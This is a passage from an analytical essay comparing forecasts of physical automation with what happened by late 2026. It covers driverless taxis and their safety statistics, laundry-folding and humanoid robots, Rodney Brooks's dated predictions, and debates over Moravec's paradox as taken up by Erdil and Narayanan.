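| BI Intelligence, 2016 | "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020" | 2020 | At most a few hundred cars could drive with nobody at the wheel |
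| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Tesla had none until 2025, and those carried an employee |

Five of the six forecasts clearly failed. The sixth, by analysts at BI Intelligence, Business Insider's research arm, is harder to judge because it counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from a driver. Many ordinary new cars could do that on a highway by 2020. Engineers call this *Level 2* automation, and the driver has to watch the road constantly. A *Level 4* car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city or good weather. Most people who read the headline probably pictured Level 4.

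The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reproduces a 2017 collection of 20 forecasts by executives in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). The deadlines for 18 had passed, and Brooks judges that none of those forecasts had come true, even late. He does not count a car as self-driving if people help it remotely, so a more lenient judge might accept some of them as late successes.

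Many people believed such forecasts. Brooks (2020) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that in 2018 the press and the public feared that truck-driving jobs, and even all manual labor, would soon disappear. He wrote this a few months before GPT-3 appeared, so he could not have shaped the memory to fit a story about language models. His recollection is therefore better evidence for the physical half of the expected order than Altman's later accounts.

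### From the desert to a taxi service

Forecasters had good reason to be optimistic, because self-driving cars had improved very fast. In March 2004, the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one traveled just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car Stanley won in just under seven hours. Two years later, six vehicles finished a course of about 60 miles on a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers.

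Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and began testing cars on public roads in 2009. The Google team's first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel having to intervene. They achieved this by late 2010, though they could attempt each route as often as they liked and needed to complete it only once without an intervention.

In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. Google turned the project into a company, Waymo, the next year. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 in suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain. It opened them to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Getting from the hundred-mile routes to a public service in an easy place took ten years, and opening one fully in a difficult city took almost four more.

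Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started regular service in downtown San Francisco before Waymo. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise was slow to tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permit that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that the authorities were also worried about robotaxis causing traffic jams and getting in the way of emergency crews. General Motors closed the service in December 2024.

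### The long tail of rare situations

Pulling over after a collision is the right thing to do unless someone is under the car. Driving has an enormous number of such exceptions, which engineers call the *long tail*, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations from common to rare. Each exception is rare, but a car that drives far enough will keep encountering them.

A simple model shows why testing deals with the tail so slowly. Suppose a car meets situation *i* at an average rate of λ<sub>i</sub> times per mile, and that engineers fix each problem the first time they see it. After *n* miles of testing, the rate at which the car meets situations that are still new is

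*r*(*n*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub>*n*</sup>

If there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and each comes up once in a million miles, an untested car meets one every 1,000 miles. After 3 million miles of testing, the engineers have seen 95 percent of the kinds, and the car meets a new one only every 20,000 miles. If there are instead 100,000 kinds and each comes up once in 100 million miles, an untested car also meets one every 1,000 miles. But after the same 3 million miles, the engineers have seen only 3 percent of the kinds, and the car still meets a new one about every 1,000 miles.

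Real roads have both common and very rare problems, so progress on driverless cars is fast at first and then slows down. The DARPA races and Google's first routes came during the fast period. People who assumed progress would continue at that rate expected driverless cars by about 2017.

Brooks gives an example from the steep San Francisco street where he lives. A delivery truck had stopped outside his house with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks made it back off by walking toward it. He thinks it had not detected the delivery driver. It eventually turned around, probably because Waymo staff had instructed it to.

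Some rare situations also affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but sometimes sent a request to a person to confirm that this was safe. This had worked well in smaller power cuts, but now so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

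The number of such requests shows how different a demonstration is from a service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports figures from the state's regulator for July to September 2026. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, and remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. At that rate, the chance that a ten-mile demonstration needs no help is

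e<sup>−10/206</sup> ≈ 0.95

A company could therefore give 20 demonstrations and expect 19 to go perfectly. A fleet of that size, using the same car, would need help about 1,760 times a day. An engineer at the wheel can take over during a demonstration, but a car with nobody at the wheel has to detect the problem itself, stop somewhere safe, and wait. Waymo's service depends on that ability at least as much as on having learned to handle rare situations.

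This partly supports Brooks's complaint that these cars are not really driverless. But the remote staff usually advise a car, for example on which way to turn, and do not steer it. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. The California figures suggest that they need it far less often, unless staff also answer many questions while the cars are moving.

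### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

On November 4, 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in 14 American cities, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported 15 cities a few days earlier, with 15 more planned. About two-thirds of the rides are in California, where Waymo averaged about 357,000 a week in September.

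Waymo's growth has slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they could pass a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. They instead took another year and a half to double. After several safety incidents, Waymo stopped using freeways from May 2026 until the end of July, and its rides in California fell over the summer. Hubbard also found that the cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles with no passenger.

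Waymo's service still appears to lose a lot of money. Waymo is part of a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear.

Other companies are further behind. Amazon's Zoox ran small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of the year. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front seat. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that every Tesla taxi still had a person inside or in a car following right behind. In China, Baidu reported in autumn 2025 that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo had given that spring. Two smaller Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony AI, also run driverless taxis.

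Driverless trucks came later than driverless taxis, though many people had expected highways to be easier than city streets. A loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, and it cannot safely stop in a highway lane to wait for advice. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety.

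### How safe the taxis are

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to demonstrate that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. For that chance to fall to 5 percent, the fleet needs

*n* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

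American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, 17 years after Google's first tests. Researchers therefore mostly compare injuries, which are more common than deaths.

| Source | What it counts | Reduction compared with human drivers |
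|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Insurance claims, 25.3 million miles | Claims for injury | 92% |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, to December 2024 | Crashes that people would normally report to the police | 68% |

Waymo's published figures imply that its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The 82 percent reduction in crashes with any injury depends partly on an estimate that police never hear about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

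The insurance study that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes also compared Waymo's cars with recent models that have modern driver assistance, and Waymo's injury claims were still 90 percent lower. This comparison addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in four cities. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall, based on just 64 Waymo crashes. According to Collision Repair Mag, the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for injuries, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the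 five areas, at 90 percent. The two analyses count different crashes in different years, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the streets that its cars use most, which probably matters a lot in San Francisco. Both analyses find a benefit in that city, but its size is uncertain.

These results don't apply to roads in general. As Quartz (2026) points out, the cars drive only in cities that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. There is also little evidence yet about driving in snow, because Waymo's safety figures come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, where heavy snow is rare. Waymo opened to the public in Denver only in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

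### One chore: folding laundry

In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels. It picked a towel out of a heap, turned it in front of its cameras until the software found two neighboring corners, grasped them and folded the towel on a table. It succeeded with all 50 previously unseen towels in the test, but took an average of 1,478 seconds, or almost 25 minutes, for each. The programmers had written the software to look for the corners of a rectangle, a rule that does not work for a shirt or a sock.

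By 2022 another team led from Berkeley had a robot, SpeedFolding, that had learned from examples where to grasp a crumpled garment. It folded garments successfully 93 percent of the time and took just under two minutes on average, while a shop employee needs a few seconds to fold a T-shirt.

Since 2024, most work on folding has used *vision-language-action models*. These are neural networks, often built on a language model that can also process images. The network receives camera images and a written instruction such as "Fold the t-shirt", and outputs a series of movements for the robot's motors. Engineers train it mainly on demonstrations in which a person guides the robot's arms through the task.

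*ALOE* (2026) describes a typical setup. Two arms take a T-shirt out of a small basket, spread it flat and fold it. The network plans 50 small movements at a time, but the robot carries out only the first five before it looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers began with 150 demonstrations, and after each attempt a person had to put the clothes back in the basket. An attempt could fail if the gripper closed on nothing or picked up several layers at once, or if the robot shook the shirt over and over, started folding before it was flat, or hit the table.

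Robots can now fold many kinds of clothing, at least in the lab. *DeMaVLA* (2026), from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and Tongji University, presents a model that learned to do this from random starting positions. When the robot failed, a person corrected it, and the engineers added the corrections to the training data.

The most useful tests involve clothes that the robot has not practiced on. *FoldBack* (2026) left one garment of each of six types out of the training, then gave the robot ten attempts at each. The robot succeeded in 40 of the 60 attempts, compared with 22 and 17 for two earlier methods. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 77 percent. The position of the clothes also mattered. The robot folded a pair of pants in 12 of 15 attempts when they lay at the same angle as in training, but in only 9 of 15 when they were turned by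 20 to 30 degrees.

*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an improvement over a strong earlier model, π0.5, at folding clothes. The researchers state that they tested on the same garments used in training, in new positions, so the result doesn't show how well the model folds unfamiliar clothes. They needed 6.5 hours of demonstrations for folding and about 16 minutes for picking up fruit, a rough indication of how much harder cloth is to handle than solid objects.

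Physical Intelligence has done the best-known tests in unfamiliar homes. In April 2025 the startup reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data, for example by putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. That November it reported that a newer model had folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in an unfamiliar home. The company ran these tests itself, in a few homes it chose, but they are still evidence that the skills can transfer to new homes.

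In 2016, researchers who named a year expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within five and a half years. None of these systems meets that standard, though they have come closer in the variety of clothes they can handle than in speed or reliability. If a robot fails on one garment in three, its owner still has to do a lot of the folding.

### Humanoids and remote operation

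Videos of humanoid robots are poor evidence of what the robots can do. In many of them, a person off camera controls the robot, often with a virtual-reality headset. Such remote operation can show that the motors and hands are good enough for a task, but a person is still supplying the intelligence. Dances and somersaults usually don't involve remote operation, but engineers have optimized each movement for one particular floor, and the robot does not have to respond to anything unexpected. Housework requires a robot to act on its own in a place that nobody has prepared.

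In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot that 1X was starting to sell for home use. NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a 1X employee wearing a headset controlled it throughout. 1X planned to have its staff operate the robot in customers' homes for tasks it had not yet learned, partly to collect training data.

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every plan he knew of for humanoids in homes relied on remote operators. He also wrote that the robots could not get up by themselves after a fall, ran for minutes on a battery, and were dangerous to stand near when they walked. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells warehouse robots on wheels, but he has also built humanoids since 1992. The Wall Street Journal had reported a few days earlier that the heads of several humanoid companies also thought the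 machines were overhyped and mostly not yet useful.

*HAF-VLA* (2026), published in October, tested a humanoid robot controlled by a learned model, with no remote operator. Its tasks included picking up clothes scattered on a bed and loading them into a washing machine, taking a garment off a drying rod and hanging it in a wardrobe, and half-kneeling to water plants. The robot had to walk, bend and handle objects in the same task, which few earlier systems could do. But the researchers chose the tasks and trained the robot for each one, so it is still far from a machine that can do the laundry in any house.

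A home is much harder for robots than a factory because nobody has simplified the home, which is the reason Herbert Simon gave in 1960. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the huge variety of unfamiliar objects and the length of household tasks among the difficulties. Brooks thinks that demonstrations often avoid the difficulty by using movie sets instead of real homes, with wide, clear paths and no people.

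### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a list of forecasts that he promised to grade every year until 2050. He argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Most of his dates are the earliest at which he thought something could happen.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Record by late 2026 |
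|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Nearly true of San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
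| Lab demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term context | 2023 | Partly met by ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that delivers a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | None |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | 2026 | None by summer |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | None |

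On cars, Brooks did far better than the executives, and his forecast for ten cities was off by only a year. His worst mistake was being too pessimistic. By his own account, Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, and it arrived eight years before that. He doesn't count this as a miss because people help the cars remotely. He describes the cars fairly, but the remote help may not matter to a passenger riding with no one in the driver's seat.

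Brooks was skeptical about robots but still too hopeful. He thought a lab might demonstrate a delivery robot in 2025, but by summer 2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. He had also hoped governments would pay for research on robots to care for the elderly, but they mostly didn't. He now thinks his dates for household robots that people can buy, 2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one, may also be too early.

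This record is less impressive than it looks, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if it happens sooner. Someone who had written 2100 beside every item would have had a better record than Brooks so far, but the predictions would have been useless. Brooks's dates were useful because they were near enough that they could soon be proved wrong, and because many well-informed people expected these things to happen earlier.

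Brooks answers "No and yes" when he asks himself whether he saw language models coming. He deserves credit for the timing of his prediction but not for its content. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. ChatGPT became a sensation in 2023, and the main idea behind it comes from a June 2017 paper. But he predicted something *beyond deep learning* (neural networks with many layers), and language models are such networks. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he still thought that the next big thing might combine neural networks with hand-written rules.

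His entry on conversation is more impressive because it correctly put capable conversational agents years ahead of household robots, which was not a common view in 2018. He thought that a lab could demonstrate such an agent by 2023 and that people might be using one by 2025. Brooks himself grades this forecast as too optimistic, because chatbots lacked a lasting memory. His list has no entries on writing, programming or making pictures.

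### Which abilities are late and which are missing

Machines can now drive in a city that engineers have mapped. This ability arrived later than companies had promised, by three years if the suburbs of Phoenix count and by seven if only a city like San Francisco does. But it did not arrive late compared with language. Waymo's public service opened five months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and before Copilot or DALL·E was announced. A 2013 forecast that some machine would drive paying passengers before any machine could write a decent program on request would have been roughly right.

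The main difference between ChatGPT and Waymo was how fast they spread. Hundreds of millions of people could use ChatGPT within a year or so of its release because it needed only a web browser. Waymo needs a car for every ride, a map of every street, a depot, a permit and staff to send out when, for example, a passenger leaves a door open. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or around one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drove. PwC's forecast that driverless vehicles would reach scale in the mid-2030s no longer looks pessimistic.

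Most of the promises of the 2010s implied vehicles that could drive anywhere, in any weather and without help, and no vehicle can do this yet. Self-driving trucks can drive a fixed highway route, but their commercial use has hardly begun.

Household work is much further behind. Laundry folding has arrived late, and only as a laboratory skill that is too slow and unreliable to sell on its own. Robots that can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb the stairs and put things away have not arrived, and neither have robots that can provide physical care. In the summer of 2026, Brooks knew of no robot, even in a lab, that could repeatedly and reliably help an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet.

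## Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" at perceiving and moving around. This observation, now called *Moravec's paradox*, suggested that machines might prove new theorems before they could do the laundry. Few institutions expected that order in the 2010s.

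Moravec explained the paradox by evolution, and *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes the passage at length. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". People are still bad at it, but they don't notice because until recently they had no competition. They also overlook their skill at seeing and moving, because everyone has it.

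So the argument is mostly about how good humans are at each task. Human brains didn't evolve to play chess, so beating them at it is easier for a program than matching their skill at picking up the pieces, one of the things they do best, is for a robot.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Calculations of π illustrate the gap in arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits by hand, and made a mistake that spoiled everything after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

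### Where the rule put language

Moravec's argument clearly implied that machines would reason before they could move about and handle things. That order was right, though he expected robots to be doing simple chores by about 2010. It is much less clear what the argument implied about fluent language.

Language evolved recently, so judged by age alone it should be easy for machines. But conversation also depends on common sense, which Moravec considered hard for them. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) still thought that reasoning programs would not achieve "comprehensive verbal common sense" in the coming decades. He meant programs built on explicit rules, and he may well have been right about those.

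The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued from the same evolutionary history in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He wrote that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, so language and reason "may actually be relatively easy to achieve", provided the older abilities they depend on are in place. He therefore proposed that AI researchers aim for the intelligence of a mouse first. He wrote that neural networks could not yet approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that nobody could build a machine that loads a dishwasher.

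Someone who accepted the evolutionary argument could therefore expect fluent language either before or after a robot that can load a dishwasher. Which comes first depends on whether a machine needs an animal's skills before it can learn to talk. We can't tell from evolution, because every creature that learned to talk already had those skills.

### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tried to turn the paradox into a more precise rule. Erdil thought the age of a skill was not enough to base a forecast on. Basic communication is old, for example, but computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do.

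He began with how much information the brain holds. It has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and at one byte each that comes to 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Erdil puts the genome at 400 megabytes, which looks too low, but the difference hardly matters because the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much. Moravec made a similar comparison in 1998, between the brain's 100 billion neurons and the genome's few billion bits.

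The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. Erdil concluded that it can carry only the brain's general design, its method of learning, and some basic instincts. A person acquires the rest in one lifetime. On this view, evolution is comparable to designing a neural network and deciding how to train it, and childhood is comparable to the training itself.

Next he compared the brain's resources with those of AI. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30. Growing up therefore takes

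(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) × 10⁹ = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Leading AI systems already used at least this much computing, and they trained on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. If they also learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be better than people at everything. They weren't, so the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks.

Erdil expected those better methods where evolution had plenty of time to improve the design and where the improvement helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning fails the first because it is too new, and communication fails the second because an animal gains little from being eloquent if the rest of its species can't understand it.

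Forecasters could measure how much people differ in an ability. When natural selection has strongly optimized an ability, nearly everyone ends up close to the same high level. No one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbor's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by the gap between ordinary performers and the best, so they think chess is harder than walking. Erdil's rule is that machines should first master the tasks on which people with the same amount of practice differ most, especially if there is plenty of training data.

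#### Two doubtful steps

Walking could still be partly innate in people despite the small genome. Zador started from the same mismatch, which he called the "genomic bottleneck", and concluded that most animal behavior is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) puts the genome five or six orders of magnitude short of what it would need to specify every connection in the human cortex separately. But a short set of rules can produce an enormous number of connections, much as a few lines of code can draw an elaborate pattern.

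Erdil's order survives this objection. If people are born with some of their skill at moving, that is one more advantage over a robot.

Measuring how much people differ is a bigger problem. In the comments under a copy of Erdil's essay, one reader objected that people differ hugely in physical skill, pointing to Olympic gymnasts. Another replied that the rule is about old activities such as walking and running. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine. That is 4.5 times as long, but an ordinary person given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to the best chess players. The reply is reasonable, but it compares marathon times with chess results. The two have no common scale, so a forecaster has a lot of freedom to choose a measure that gives the expected answer.

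Driving also fits the rule poorly. Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public, in an area where driving was easy, before programmers had GitHub Copilot. Under the rule, driving should have come late, because most adults learn to do it adequately and it depends on visual skills that evolved long ago.

### Erdil's list in December 2026

Erdil named the work he expected machines to do earlier and later, though without dates.

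| Work | Erdil's order | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics | Early | AI proves new theorems | Right |
| Abstract parts of other research, including AI research | Early | Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development | Probably right |
| Software engineering | Early | AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and people still direct and check the work | Right |
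| Digital art and music | Early | Both compete with professional work | Right, but largely known in 2024 |
| Novels | Early | Many sell, but none is both good and written with little human help | Partly right |
| Parts of senior management that can be done remotely | Early, mainly as help for managers | No clear measure | Not scored |
| Car mechanics and plumbers | Late | No robot does either job | Right so far |
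| Surgeons | Late | Surgeons use robots, but a person controls the instruments | Right so far |

This is a good list, and nothing on it is clearly wrong, but it is poor evidence for the evolutionary explanation behind it because most of it extends a pattern that was already obvious. Erdil published it on December 27, 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. By then, image generators, music generators and coding assistants were in wide use, and no robot could reliably wash dishes. Erdil himself cited the arrival of chatbots before autonomous robots as an example of the rule at work.

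Mathematics is the exception, because there Erdil made a real forecast against expert opinion. He put mathematics in his early group and suggested that paid experts and computer-generated examples could make up for the shortage of data. A year earlier, AI researchers had still put publishable theorems last among their original milestones. However, AI had already reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad when Erdil made his forecast.

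A much simpler rule would have produced nearly the same list. In 2023 Frey and Osborne had suggested that machines can potentially do whatever people can do remotely. We can tell the two rules apart by looking at remote work that relies heavily on perception, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen. Erdil's rule implies that machines should be slow to learn this.

For a while, AI lagged in tasks that depend on perception, as Moravec's paradox predicts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI's progress in several fields by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Tesla's self-driving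 software was improving slowly, doubling its performance about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning.

The evidence for perception as the cause is mixed. In one test of computer use, about three-quarters of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on a similar test in which they could read a web page's underlying text, so perception can't be the whole explanation. The gap in simple tasks didn't last long. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the leading models completed 79 to 83 percent of the tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, which take a person about two minutes each.

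Others have applied the paradox and reached different answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025), which appeared four months after Erdil's essay, also lists surgery and plumbing as hard to automate, but adds music, dance and visual arts. It isn't a careful source, but it shows how much the result depends on what the forecaster counts as a physical skill.

### Narayanan's objection

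The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that the paradox has no predictive value. He wrote that testing it would require taking a sample of tasks, finding out how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results, which nobody had done. Researchers had relied instead on memorable examples of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, and had left out tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

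| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Spotting hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

The top-left tasks, which are easy for both people and machines, are too dull for anyone to discuss, though programmers solve thousands of them. Serious researchers mostly avoid the bottom-right tasks because they are so hard for both. Anyone who looks only at the other two cells will find that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

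A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each cell holds the same number of tasks, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Suppose also that researchers notice every task in the two interesting cells, but only a share *s* of the tasks in the other two. Among the tasks they notice, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

φ = (*s*² − 1) / (1 + *s*)² = −(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

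If they notice only one in ten of the dull or hopeless tasks, the correlation is −0.82, which looks like a strong paradox even though there was no relation to begin with.

Some recent tests come closer to the plot that Narayanan asked for, and their results mostly go against the popular version of the paradox. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three AI models on five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Within each kind, the puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations of 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. METR likewise found that in many fields, though not in video understanding, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

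The exceptions appear when we compare different kinds of task. *CogToM* (2026) tested language models on understanding what other people know, see and intend. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly tracked how often two human experts agreed on the answer. But on one group of questions about perception, the experts always agreed and the models averaged under 30 percent accuracy.

These results are consistent if difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines well within a field but poorly between fields. A harder Sudoku is harder for both people and machines, but knowing that people find Sudoku harder than walking doesn't help someone build a robot. Erdil seems to have held a similar view. He explicitly rejected the idea that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and thought evolution had obscured the connection by favoring some abilities over others.

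### All tasks or paid tasks

Forecasters of automation care about paid work, which excludes examples such as tic-tac-toe, but Narayanan's objection still partly applies. Connecting telephone calls and adding columns of figures were paid jobs that people found fairly easy, and machines took them over long ago. Picking stocks is a paid job that is hard for both people and machines. A forecaster who assumed that machines would start with whatever people find hardest would have expected them to replace fund managers before switchboard operators.

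The objection applies much less to Moravec's original claim. He compared reasoning with perception and movement, and comparing two named groups doesn't require a sample of every task. A reader made a similar point in reply to Narayanan at AI as Normal Technology, arguing that a chess position fits in 32 bytes, while no practical amount of data would fully describe a flower. On this account, the paradox is about abstractions and physical reality, and tic-tac-toe is irrelevant to it.

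Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's theory to more than 19,000 paid tasks that AI researchers had not chosen. The tasks came from O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used. Three AI models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much people differ at it, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better methods than a neural network. Schaal averaged the four scores and gave each job's core tasks double weight. Management, science and technical jobs were rated the most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance jobs the least. Graphic designers were near the top and power-line repairers near the bottom. Scores tended to be higher in better-paid occupations and lower in those that Frey and Osborne had thought most at risk.

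Because these tasks cover the whole American labor market, researchers' taste in problems can't explain the result. But the scores are subjective ratings by language models whose training data included text about ChatGPT. The instructions also gave software debugging as an example of a task with abundant data, and Schaal concedes that such examples may have influenced the answers. The index agrees well with earlier ratings of what GPT-4 could help with (a correlation of 0.72), as you would expect if the scores partly reflected what AI could already do. The index will be more useful in ten years, when researchers can compare it with what happened.

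The narrower rule holds up fairly well for paid work. Machines have been slow to learn jobs that consist mostly of handling varied objects in surroundings that nobody has simplified. The wider rule, that machines learn tasks in reverse order of their difficulty for humans, is false.

### Computer vision changed sides

Narayanan's best evidence against even the narrower rule is computer vision. Recognizing objects was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Then, around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at it, and people stopped using the example. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Moravec's list of hard things therefore included a problem whose solution was largely known, but computers were too slow to show that it worked.

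The dates are also a problem for the evolutionary argument. Eyes are hundreds of millions of years older than speech, yet machines could name the objects in a photograph several years before they could write a coherent page. They also wrote fluently before they produced new theorems, although mathematics is much younger than language. The usual defense is that animals use their eyes mainly to find their way around and catch things, so labeling a photograph captures only a small part of what they do. That is true, but it limits the rule to little more than movement and the use of the hands.

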